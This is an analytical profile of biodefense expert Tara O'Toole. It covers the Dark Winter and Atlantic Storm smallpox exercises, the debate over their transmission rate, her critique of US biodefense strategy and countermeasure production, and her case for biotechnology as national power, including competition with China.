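# Tara O'Toole on biodefense, biotechnology and AI-enabled biological threats

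## Who is Tara O'Toole, and what did the smallpox exercises show?

Tara O'Toole is an American physician who has worked on biodefense since the late 1990s. Biodefense means the measures a country takes to prevent, detect, contain and recover from biological attacks, and O'Toole also uses the word for measures against natural epidemics. She is best known for helping to write Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), two exercises in which senior political figures had to manage a smallpox attack. She later ran research at the US Department of Homeland Security and then led biotechnology work at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US national security agencies. She has argued for stronger American biodefense and for biotechnology as a source of national power, and has spoken a few times about AI and biological weapons.

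### From Baltimore clinics to In-Q-Tel

O'Toole trained in internal medicine and treated patients in community health centres in east Baltimore as part of the US Public Health Service, according to *Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's profile and the fullest account of her career. From 1989 to 1993 she was a senior analyst at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions. She then joined the Clinton administration as assistant secretary of energy for environment, safety and health. Much of that job concerned the nuclear weapons complex. She oversaw assessments of the chemicals and fissile material left in place when weapons production stopped, and she led the government's study of Cold War experiments that had exposed people to radiation. The profile dates the post to 1994–98, but 1993–97 is better supported. *Nominations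 of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients* (2011), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' printed record of a June 2009 hearing, gives those years and includes O'Toole's recollection of a first nomination in 1993.

Biographies also differ on O'Toole's role at her next employer, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. According to *Tara O'Toole*, a profile from the Washington think tank CNAS, she founded it with D.A. Henderson, an epidemiologist famous for his part in eradicating smallpox, and directed it from 2001 to 2005. The centre's own account, *Our History* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security), names Henderson alone as founder, in 1998. According to ORAU's *Tara O'Toole, MD*, a biography from her Homeland Security years, she was one of the original members and became director in 2001. Henderson took a federal post that November.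 The 2005 end date cannot be right, because CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003) reported that O'Toole, her deputy Thomas Inglesby and all the centre's staff were leaving for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Their new Center for Biosecurity started work on 1 November 2003, and O'Toole ran it until 2009.

As under secretary for science and technology from 2009 to 2013, she ran Homeland Security's research, which ranged from explosives detection to cybersecurity. She also won funding to start building a high-containment laboratory for animal diseases.

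In 2014 O'Toole joined In-Q-Tel, which links the US intelligence agencies with start-ups that already have venture capital backing. In-Q-Tel looks for products that could be ready for use within about three years. O'Toole was executive vice president until August 2021 and has been a senior fellow since then. She worked mainly on B.Next, In-Q-Tel's unit for biotechnology relevant to epidemics and national security.

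### Dark Winter, June 2001

In a tabletop exercise, participants role-play a crisis, making decisions as controllers feed them a scripted scenario. Before Dark Winter, O'Toole had written her own smallpox scenario. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999) describes an attack in a city of 2.5 million during a visit by the vice-president. Its stated aim was to provoke thought about how institutions would cope. In Dark Winter, people who had held high office role-played the response to a smallpox attack.

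The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The idea came from John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. O'Toole and Inglesby wrote and ran the exercise with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of the research company ANSER, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The players formed a National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn, as president, at a mock press conference.

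O'Toole also appears in the full script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), as deputy health secretary and chair of the committee that briefs the council on the epidemic and its options.

The council met three times. At the first meeting, set on 9 December 2002, it learned of 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected ones in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Someone had presumably released the virus around 1 December. The disease had no treatment and would kill at least 30% of those who caught it. The briefers estimated that 80% of the population was susceptible. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and the first deliveries from a contract for 40 million more were not due until 2004.

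The council therefore had to ration the vaccine. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and doing that and also sending a share to every state at once would leave 1.4 million. All three options reserved 2.5 million doses for the armed forces because Iraqi troops were massing on the Kuwaiti border.

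By the second meeting, on 15 December, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, 300 people had died and 1.25 million doses remained. Rationing had collapsed because health workers could not identify contacts quickly enough and more and more people were counted as essential workers. From 11 December, under political pressure, officials sent a million doses each to Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania and half a million to each of the other twelve affected states. Those doses, the 1.75 million for the military and the 1.25 million remaining account for the whole stockpile.

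Other measures had failed too. Contacts ignored requests to stay at home. The federal disaster plan relied on hospitals in unaffected areas to take overflow patients, but officials did not want to move contagious people around the country, and those hospitals had no spare staff. Twenty of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals closed. A fictional governor of Texas shut the border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of vaccination and urged neighbouring states to do the same.

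On 22 December the count was 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. At 100 contacts per patient, investigators would have had to trace 1.6 million people. O'Toole then showed the council a projection for each generation, or round, of infection: 3,000 cases in the first, 30,000 in the second, 300,000 in the third and 3 million in the fourth, with a million dead by 6 February. The figures were marked "highly speculative" on the slide. The last message to the players was an anonymous threat of further attacks, including with anthrax and plague, unless US forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week.

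O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, drew lessons from how the players responded. In most arguments, the players divided according to the office they held. State leaders wanted to make their own decisions about isolation and border closures, and to keep command of the National Guard, which they relied on for supplies. Several federal players wanted the president to command the Guard. Some players proposed a quarantine around affected areas before anyone understood how it would affect deliveries of food and medicine.

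The designers chose the size of the epidemic, so it is not a finding. The exercise was much better evidence of how the government would function, because many of the constraints on the players were real. The actual vaccine stockpile was about as small as the one in the script. A memo to the "attorney general" noted that the health secretary could issue federal quarantine regulations but had never done so. Experienced people could not agree on who was in charge, and they lacked the information they needed, even though the controllers gave them more detail on the location and number of cases than a real council would probably have had.

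Nunn told a House committee a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Few people outside the field paid attention until the attacks of 11 September. According to Pitt Med, Vice President Dick Cheney then watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. The Hopkins centre, an organiser of Dark Winter, regards the exercise as "highly influential" in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine, and the timing is consistent with that.

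### Atlantic Storm, January 2005

Atlantic Storm shifted the focus from states to nations. O'Toole's Pittsburgh centre and two transatlantic partners staged it in Washington on 14 January 2005 as a summit of heads of government. Madeleine Albright represented the United States, Bernard Kouchner France and Jerzy Buzek Poland, while Gro Harlem Brundtland played the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), a post she had previously held. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in busy airports and transport centres. Outbreaks appeared first in Istanbul, Frankfurt and Rotterdam and later the same day in the United States. Confirmed cases rose from 51 to 3,320 over four and a half hours of play.

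The central question was who would share vaccine with whom. Countries without cases came under pressure to help those that had them. As the virus reached more countries, leaders faced voters who wanted to keep the doses for themselves, and the leaders became less willing to share, as Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports. The leaders discussed diluting the vaccine to stretch the supply, closing borders and using troops to enforce quarantine. They also disagreed over whether to vaccinate only around known cases or whole populations, which determines how much vaccine a country can spare. Most looked to the WHO to coordinate the response, but it didn't have the staff or money to do so.

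Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar and the most persistent critic of both exercises, called Atlantic Storm "science fiction" because he did not believe terrorists could make the dry-powder smallpox it required. Critics have also said that Atlantic Storm used an unrealistically high transmission rate, but Relias Media gave the ratio as one to three and called it relatively conservative. The rate of 10 that O'Toole later had to defend was used in Dark Winter.

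### The dispute over a rate of ten

The secondary transmission rate, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Dark Winter put it at 10. If the first generation has 3,000 cases, generation *n* has 3,000 × *R*ⁿ⁻¹, so three further generations at a rate of 10 give 3 million. The starting figure of 3,000 is secure, since it is on O'Toole's slide and Nunn repeated it in testimony to the Senate. The later figures depend on *R*, and because the calculation multiplies by it three times, a modest disagreement about the rate leads to a very large one about the number of deaths.

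Leitenberg complained that the designers had tripled the normal rate, which made the outbreak nearly impossible to contain and guaranteed a "disastrous outcome" whatever the players did. When President Obama nominated O'Toole to the Homeland Security post in 2009, a May article in *Wired* reported the critics' charge that the exercises had exaggerated the threat and so encouraged needless growth in the number of research laboratories.

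Published estimates mostly support the critics. The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reported in 1999 that even in winter and spring a patient "seldom infected as many as five other persons". Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, assumed a rate of 3. In their model, quarantine alone could stop the outbreak if health workers isolated at least half of those with overt symptoms every day. Gani and Leach (2001), in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations*, put the rate between 3.5 and 6. Both papers appeared at the end of 2001, too late for the designers to use. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found a median first-generation rate of 2 and a range of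 0 to 38. Most of those outbreaks had fewer than five cases and ended within one generation.

| Rate | Who used or found it | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bhatnagar and colleagues (median) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 6 | Gani and Leach (upper figure) | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 |
| 10 | Dark Winter | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

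O'Toole answered the critics' questions, which Senator Carl Levin had raised, at her nomination hearing before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 10 June 2009. She said the transmission rate depends on circumstances as well as on the virus. Her team had started with cases in which travellers brought smallpox back into Europe shortly before its eradication. They excluded cases in which nobody else caught it, since doctors of that period recognised smallpox and isolated patients quickly. They also kept only winter outbreaks, because the virus survives better in cool, dry air and "a thinking enemy" would choose that season. This left six outbreaks, with a rate of between 9.3 and 17.3. She added that Americans in 2001 were more vulnerable than those Europeans, because 42% had never been vaccinated and most doctors had never seen a case. She therefore called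 a rate of 10 "reasonable and conservative".

The reasoning suits a worst case but is weak as an estimate of what would probably happen. Leaving out every importation that didn't spread raises the average, and six outbreaks are few. They also show spread before anyone has responded, whereas the projection holds the rate at 10 for three successive generations, with the whole country on alert. The point about immunity is fair, since many Europeans in those outbreaks had been vaccinated, but Gani and Leach got their 3.5 to 6 from isolated populations with almost no immunity. O'Toole also cited a 2001 article in *Nature*, without naming it, as putting the rate at 4 to 12. It was probably Gani and Leach's, whose main estimate is lower than the range she gave.

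Kerrod, Geddes and colleagues (2005), in *Surveillance and Control Measures during Smallpox Outbreaks*, judged that targeted surveillance and containment had worked in the past, but that recent data were too scarce to predict the effect of a deliberate release precisely. An outlier of 38 in the record is a reason for planners to look at bad cases, as long as they label them as such.

O'Toole went further and told the senators that the choice of rate "does not change the scenario in any way", which was only partly true. The script allowed for 100 contacts per patient. On that assumption, the first three generations would produce 3.9 million contacts at a rate of 3, well within a stockpile of 12 million doses, but 33 million at a rate of 10. The rate therefore determines whether vaccinating contacts is feasible, and whether the projection ends in a million deaths or closer to 27,000. But the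 vaccine in Dark Winter ran out because governors and the public demanded it, not because of the rate. Officials had handed out nearly 11 million doses by the time there were 2,000 cases. Hospital staff shortages and quarrels over the National Guard would also have arisen in a much smaller epidemic.

Lieberman put a second criticism to her, that the exercises had diverted money to biodefense from more important public health needs. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how likely an attack is, which neither exercise tested, because both begin with the attack already under way. O'Toole had been fairly restrained in what she wrote about likelihood. Her 1999 scenario opens with the judgement that smallpox virus "is not widely available" and that only terrorists backed by the resources of a rogue state could obtain and use it. The FBI memo in the Dark Winter script similarly treats an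 attack by a domestic group without a state sponsor as virtually impossible. At the hearing she defended the spending on other grounds, saying that she made "no apologies" for wanting a stronger biodefense and that much remained to be done.

Lieberman called the dispute over the rate "an academic debate" and her answer excellent. Security Magazine's *O'Toole Confirmed as DHS Science, Tech Czar* (2009) reported that Senator John McCain delayed the nomination with a hold over a separate issue, past lobbying work. The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on 4 November 2009.

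## What does O'Toole think is wrong with United States biodefense?

O'Toole (2019) gave her fullest criticism of United States biodefense in testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 20 November. She argued that biological threats were changing quickly while the government still relied on slow drug development, fixed stockpiles and a national strategy without the authority or money to carry it out.

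### Why the threat has changed

O'Toole told the senators that scientists' ability to read, write and edit DNA was improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in complexity about every two years. The techniques are dual-use, meaning that they can do harm as well as good. People who can alter a virus to make a vaccine can also make a virus more virulent, or help it escape standard tests and resist existing drugs. She expected many more people to acquire these skills as industry adopted the techniques and AI improved them.

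O'Toole said no enforceable treaty stands in the way of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans them but has no inspection system. Cross and Carus explain in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025) that such a system would be hard to design because weapons research closely resembles civilian research. Inspectors would need very intrusive access and might still miss violations.

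O'Toole also said that natural outbreaks had become more frequent and more damaging over the previous two decades. She blamed trade, travel, crowded cities and human intrusion into remote ecosystems. Her examples included SARS, Ebola, Zika and the African swine fever epidemic that had killed more than 300 million pigs in Asia. Six weeks after she spoke, China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases. *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarises a World Bank chapter in which more recent modelling puts the chance of another pandemic on that scale at roughly 50% over 25 years. Some of the modellers work for Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells biotechnology services.

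O'Toole treated attacks and natural epidemics together, which made her case depend less on the likelihood of an attack, since faster vaccine production would help in either. Cross and Carus object to merging natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks into one existential threat, which they think exaggerates the harm and diverts limited resources. Their objection is a fair reply to O'Toole's warning that man-made pathogens "could be an existential threat", but a weaker reply to her case for faster vaccines, which natural epidemics alone could justify.

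### The 2018 National Biodefense Strategy

In 2016 Congress ordered the executive branch to examine how agencies would respond to a biological attack. The Washington Times (2018) reported that officials found responsibilities spread over 15 agencies, with no clear leader. In response, the Trump administration published a strategy on 18 September 2018 that covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together.

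O'Toole called it a "detailed and coherent declaration" of what the country needed against natural epidemics. Her criticisms were that it:

- showed no urgency about deliberate, covert attacks, which could do far more damage than a natural outbreak;
- set no priorities;
- gave officials responsibilities without matching authority;
- provided no new money;
- had no means of keeping track of fast-moving biotechnology;
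- lacked an ambitious plan for developing biodefense technology, the fault she considered critical.

The first criticism is partly about emphasis, because the *National Biodefense Strategy* does mention terrorists and adversaries seeking biological weapons, and the accelerating pace of biotechnology. Officials launched it on the anniversary of the 2001 anthrax letters and spoke of biological weapons alongside nuclear ones, according to the White House's *Press Briefing National Biodefense Strategy* (2018).

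Her point about authority is stronger. The White House (2018) named the health secretary, Alex Azar, as federal lead and set up a Cabinet-level steering committee, but Azar had to coordinate departments whose budgets he did not control. The Cipher Brief's *The Battle Against Deadly Biological Threats* describes biodefense funding as split among many congressional committees and at least 10 departments and agencies. Azar's review was supposed to guide later budget requests, but it did not itself provide new money.

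By April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, O'Toole was harsher. At an online event recorded in CSIS's *Synthetic Biology and National Security*, she called the document "more aspirational than it was a strategy". She said it had no action plan with resources attached and that the government had largely not implemented it. Al Mauroni, who writes on weapons of mass destruction and thinks many experts exaggerate biological threats, is equally critical. His *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) dismisses it as a summary of work already under way. If O'Toole was right that the strategy was largely not carried out, the pandemic is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

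### Making countermeasures to order

Medical countermeasures are the diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments used against a biological threat. A government that stockpiles them has to guess the threat years ahead and may have nothing useful against a new pathogen. O'Toole called stockpiles expensive and "inevitably inadequate". She wanted the United States to be able to design countermeasures after an outbreak began and manufacture enough of them quickly enough to affect its course.

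Messenger RNA vaccines were the first big test of this idea. They carry genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. To make a vaccine for a different virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. In April 2020 O'Toole recalled a 2014 prediction by the synthetic biologist Ron Weiss that using RNA as a delivery platform would transform the field. She said Moderna's vaccine was a chance to find out whether he was right.

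Moderna settled on a design for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The vaccine worked, and US regulators authorised it that December. This strongly supports O'Toole's belief in rapid design. But testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and more than 300,000 Americans had died by the time regulators authorised the vaccine.

Those eleven months are also a reason to keep stockpiles. The projection in Dark Winter reached a million deaths in little over two months, so a vaccine designed after the attack would have come too late. Smallpox is a known virus and its vaccine already exists, so the vaccine is a good candidate for a stockpile. O'Toole said in 2020 that the pandemic had "proven that we cannot rely on stockpiles", which is right about new pathogens but too sweeping for known ones such as smallpox.

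O'Toole thinks diagnostics were a failure from the start. She said in April 2020 that the country could not make enough tests to reopen the economy, and she doubted that the big diagnostics companies would catch up. She wanted a national plan to decide which tests were needed, then a major push to make them, including tests that people could read at home like a pregnancy test. She thought the technology already existed and that Americans did not have it essentially because of "a market failure".

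She was right that home tests were feasible. Regulators authorised the first one for sale without a prescription that December. But the market was only part of the problem. The government also made two mistakes that better technology would not have corrected. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to use their own.

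O'Toole's plan also called for live data on outbreaks, so that officials could see where a disease was spreading and decide what to do. She said commercial users already had suitable tools. COVID-19 also exposed the lack of such data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the pandemic as a stress test to identify failures in existing biological monitoring.

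### Who should build it

O'Toole wanted the Defense Department to do more in biodefense. She told the senators that the key test, vaccine and treatment used in the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak would not have been available without the department's research money. Yet the biotechnology office of DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, had fewer than 50 people. She suggested a review of the department's biodefense programmes to improve coordination, encourage risk-taking and put rapid countermeasures first. She also asked for contracts that suited small biotechnology companies. In 2020 she explained that a government contract can take months or years to arrange, while a start-up is using up its cash. In-Q-Tel's business was to bridge that gap, so she knew the problem well and had an institutional interest in the solution.

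O'Toole had run a government research organisation. In the testimony she said that at Homeland Security she had overseen the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which studies biological threats and helps to investigate attacks. She had also supported the new National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, an animal disease laboratory for which she won construction funds. Both fit her later argument, in which she wanted a more realistic understanding of threats and counted agriculture among the likely targets.

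She did not mention BioWatch, the department's network of air samplers, which checks for a handful of biological agents in more than 30 cities. Its history suggests that getting a better detector into use can be harder than inventing one. Mauroni recalls that a contractor offered an improved version years ago, but it cost more and the department could not test it properly. Congress held back money for upgrades, and nobody wanted to be responsible for closing a system that might one day detect an attack.

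### Are biological weapons comparable to nuclear weapons?

O'Toole's boldest claim in the 2019 testimony was that the secret American biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969, had found its weapons to match nuclear weapons in "large area coverage and lethality". She said the country had tested them in every way short of war. She repeated the comparison in April 2020. Both times she stressed that the technology dated from the 1960s, which implied that modern weapons could be worse.

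The claim has a historical basis. Cross and Carus, who are sceptical of much of the alarm about bioweapons, accept that the United States and the Soviet Union developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale. No other country is known to have done so. Field trials can show how far a cloud of microbes drifts, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would die in a real city, because that depends on the weather, how quickly doctors recognise the disease and whether treatment is available.

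Even weapons with a similar reach may not be equally useful. Cross and Carus call the military effectiveness of biological weapons unproven. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, against China in the Second World War, and smaller attacks have achieved little or nothing. The United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. A government that wants to deter its enemies has to tell them what it has, and few would admit to having a weapon that almost every country has agreed to ban. These points don't contradict O'Toole's claim about area and lethality, but they count against her description of the old American weapons as strategic weapons "like nuclear weapons".

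The historical record gives reason to doubt that better biology will lead more states to build such weapons. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. The number of programmes is now historically low, despite decades of rapid progress in the life sciences. They conclude that governments choose weapons for their usefulness, and for bureaucratic and political reasons, rather than because a technology has become available. The threats Cross and Carus take seriously are assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock.

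Their count has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge, because intelligence agencies mostly cannot detect small covert programmes. American analysts grossly underestimated even the huge Soviet one. A low number of known programmes is therefore limited reassurance, although it does not support the idea that programmes are multiplying.

Biological terrorism has also been very rare. Graham and colleagues summarise a study that found 33 biological attacks, with nine deaths, between 1970 and 2019. But most of that period came before the tools that worried O'Toole.

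Mauroni and Cross (2025), two of the sceptics about an arms race, also criticise current policy. In *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, they say that biotechnology has transformed the threat and that the United States still relies on a 20th-century strategy for countering weapons of mass destruction, a view close to O'Toole's.

### Which faults remain in 2026?

Military planners now show more of the urgency that O'Toole found missing. Under a new strategy, the Army aims to prepare soldiers to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it* (Tucker, 2026).

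The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) finds that no government body yet has primary responsibility for detecting and preventing biological threats to the country, and that these duties are still scattered across dozens of agencies. A bill introduced in 2026 would require the White House to plan how to consolidate those duties.

The White House biosecurity staff has also shrunk. About 30 people worked on biological security there at the end of the Biden administration, but at times in President Trump's second term nobody did so full-time, according to a Washington Post investigation described in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* (August 2026). The administration also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in the spring after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic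 Republic of the Congo.

The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) says that reorganisation alone does not prove a loss of preparedness, and that it makes sense to handle pandemics and other biodefense together. It still recommends adding staff and putting the national security advisor in charge. President Biden updated the 2018 strategy in 2022, and the paper recommends that the White House revise it again and implement it.

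The Pentagon has gained a larger role through a disputed agreement, signed in August 2026, that lets the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, transfer money to it for developing countermeasures. The statement of purpose in the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* lists treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment, but not vaccines. The agreement runs until 2036 and states no sum, according to *Academy Update* (2026), a research policy newsletter. Mauroni (2026), in *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, cites press reports that the transfer is $700 million, reduced from a proposed $1.9 billion. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, defends the deal as a joint effort against pathogens, while the committee's senior Democrat, Rosa DeLauro, calls it a secretive attempt to siphon money from NIH.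 The agreement moves existing research money, whereas O'Toole had asked for new resources.

The government has moved away from O'Toole's recommendations on vaccines. Graham and colleagues report that the health department ended 22 federal investments in mRNA vaccine development in August 2025. The department said that mRNA vaccines fail to protect against upper respiratory infections and that it would favour alternatives such as whole-virus vaccines. Manufacturers of whole-virus vaccines generally have to grow the virus itself, so they cannot switch to a new pathogen just by changing a genetic sequence.

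## Why does O'Toole treat biotechnology as a source of national power?

O'Toole thinks much of industry will come to depend on reprogrammed living cells, a change she calls the biorevolution, and that the countries that lead it will be richer and more powerful. One example is the vaccine factory she hopes could be switched to a new virus by changing a genetic sequence. She made the broader argument in her April 2020 talk at the think tank CSIS, in a February 2023 paper for In-Q-Tel and in testimony to a House committee in March 2024.

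### Programming cells

DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of chemical units, and their order determines which proteins a cell makes. In *The Biorevolution*, O'Toole (2023) compares this order to the ones and zeros of computer code and concludes that biology "is programmable".

She names four technologies that make this practical. Sequencing machines read DNA. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, took 13 years and cost over $3 billion, whereas the best machines in 2023 could read a person's genome in less than a day for under $1,000. Synthesis machines write new DNA, though writing it is slower and more expensive than reading it. CRISPR tools edit DNA inside a cell by adding, removing or changing stretches of it. The fourth is large collections of biological data, which matter because researchers learn what a gene does mainly by comparing many genomes,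 increasingly with AI.

Synthetic biology combines these tools to make things. In the simplest case, scientists put a gene for a useful substance into a microbe, grow the microbe in a tank and collect the substance. Genentech, arguably the first biotechnology company, grew out of work like this in the 1970s. In her talk at CSIS, O'Toole's examples included yeast that produces opioids and fabrics based on spider silk. She also said, without giving a source, that biological processes already produced 20% of industrial chemicals.

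O'Toole's argument relies heavily on a comparison with computing. One computer can run many different programs, and if cells are programmable too, one set of methods could serve medicine, farming and manufacturing. At CSIS, O'Toole said she expected one age of technology to replace another rather than grow out of it, just as nobody had turned steam engines into jet fighters. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) also compares biotechnology to computing. Most computers were centralised industrial machines fifty years ago, and the review predicts that biotechnology will spread, as computing has, to small producers and individuals within the next two decades.

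Biotechnology resembles software more in its range of uses than in its cost. Copying software costs almost nothing and the copy behaves like the original, whereas engineered cells need feeding, mutate, and may behave differently in a factory tank than in a laboratory flask. O'Toole herself called synthetic biology unfinished, noting that fuels were an early favourite but companies lost interest for economic reasons. Amyris, an American company that engineered yeast to make fuel and later cosmetic ingredients, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Scientists may know how to make a cell produce something long before they can do it cheaply enough to compete with an oil refinery making the same product.

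### What the numbers are worth

In *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, given to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 7 March, O'Toole (2024) used figures to support her argument that biotechnology is a source of national power.

| Figure | Source she cited | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology could add $4 trillion a year to the world economy within 10–20 years | McKinsey Global Institute, 2020 | Forecast |
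| It could affect up to 20% of global economic activity by 2040 | US National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Forecast |
| China has 17 biomedical industrial clusters | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2022 | Count |
| About 85% of biotech venture capital goes to biomedicine | None | Unsourced estimate |
| The Human Genome Project generated $796 billion in 15 years | Battelle Memorial Institute, 2011 | Contested estimate |

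The $4 trillion is the top of McKinsey's range. O'Toole's 2023 paper gave the range as $2–4 trillion and noted that the result depended on the pace of innovation. McKinsey also claims that biology could produce 60% of the physical inputs to the world economy, but that figure covers what is technically possible, and much of it might never be worth making biologically.

She also cited a forecast by the investment bank TD Cowen that synthetic biology would be a market of several trillion dollars by 2025. The date may be a slip, since the market was nowhere near that size in 2025. Even the present size of the bioeconomy, the part of an economy that uses biotechnology, is uncertain. The 2023 paper cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate of about 5% of American GDP in 2016, or $959 billion, but says there is no agreed definition of which industries to count.

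Battelle's $796 billion figure measures the business activity of the genomics industry and its suppliers. Some of that activity would have happened without the project, so the figure is not a return on the roughly $3 billion the government spent. The charitable foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing equipment, paid for the study. Even without the figure, the project supports O'Toole's case for public investment, because it made sequencing much cheaper and gave researchers a reference they still use.

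### From industry to power

In *The biorevolution is here, and the US better be prepared*, published in the Washington Examiner in November 2023, O'Toole and her In-Q-Tel colleague Sarah Sewall argued that the United States had turned its lead in information technology into economic, military and diplomatic power, and that the leader in biotechnology would be able to do the same. A large industry doesn't automatically make a country powerful. Switzerland and Denmark, for example, have very successful drug companies but are not great powers. At CSIS, O'Toole listed some military uses of biotechnology, including new materials, manufacturing close to where troops are deployed and, eventually, human enhancement.

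The argument is most convincing where one country depends on another for supplies. Testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, warns that China could exploit its hold over key pharmaceutical ingredients in a crisis (FDD, 2026). A country can gain such leverage by controlling production, even if it has invented nothing.

### China's strategy

O'Toole told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in May 2020 that China had pressing domestic reasons to invest in biotechnology, but she thought it was also a route to global power (*Hearing on China's Evolving Healthcare Ecosystem*, 2020). She said China had more than 100 million diabetics, a rapidly ageing population and too few well-trained doctors. It had set a goal for biotechnology to produce 4% of GDP by 2020. O'Toole said she was not a China scholar, but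 had noticed the country's "avid appetite for biotechnologies" while looking for companies at In-Q-Tel. She cautioned that it was hard to tell how well China had funded its health plans.

By 2024 she was more confident, telling the House committee that China was "determined to become the dominant global force in biotechnology", and she added food security to its motives. Beijing had reformed drug regulation, recruited scientists from abroad and built large collections of genetic and clinical data. The 17 clusters put university biologists next to AI companies. She also cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study in which China led in synthetic biology and biomanufacturing and the United States led in medical countermeasures. The study compared countries by their share of top research papers, which is better evidence of scientific strength than of industrial success.

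O'Toole overstated one sign of China's progress. In 2020 she called a cancer drug from the Chinese company BeiGene "first-in-class", meaning the first to work in a particular way. It was the first cancer drug developed in China to win American approval, but an American drug that worked the same way had been on sale since 2013.

Her broader warning about drugs has held up well. In 2024 she said Chinese drug companies posed a genuine challenge to American ones, although the challenge was still at an early stage. The House committee's chairman wrote in a letter, described in *Select Committee warns of China's state-led push to dominate global biotechnology industry* (2026), that Chinese companies accounted for 48% of large global pharmaceutical licensing deals in 2025.

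### Good science, too few products

O'Toole credits decades of federal research funding with producing much of the science behind the biorevolution, but she sees a weakness in turning discoveries into products, especially outside medicine. After the Second World War the government paid for physics research and for national laboratories, test ranges, research reactors and particle accelerators. She calls such shared facilities and programmes translational infrastructure, and says biology never had anything comparable.

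Private investors have not filled the gap. Venture capital funds can move fast and take risks, but most want returns sooner than a new manufacturing technology can provide. They favour medicine because a successful start-up can sell itself to a large drug company. If medicine took 85% of the $28 billion that venture capitalists put into biotechnology at the 2021 peak, only about $4 billion was left for everything else. O'Toole said some companies without American backers had turned to foreign state funds, including Saudi Arabia's, which gained access to important technology without paying for the underlying research.

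Investors may also be right to stay away. O'Toole acknowledged that the markets for many non-medical products are "nascent and unproven". Public facilities would do little for a company whose product will always cost more than the petrochemical version, though they would help one that has a working process and cannot afford a large tank to test it in.

Her remedies in 2024 were mostly public investments:

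- a network of regional biofoundries, shared facilities where companies and universities can develop biological manufacturing and train staff;
- national infrastructure, computing power and standards for biological data;
- an international Plant Genome Project, since scientists had sequenced only 10% of nearly 700 food crops by 2021;
- an international effort to sequence other species, such as all 462 known North American mammals;
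- a partnership with industry to find biomarkers, measurable signs of disease that could make drug trials cheaper.

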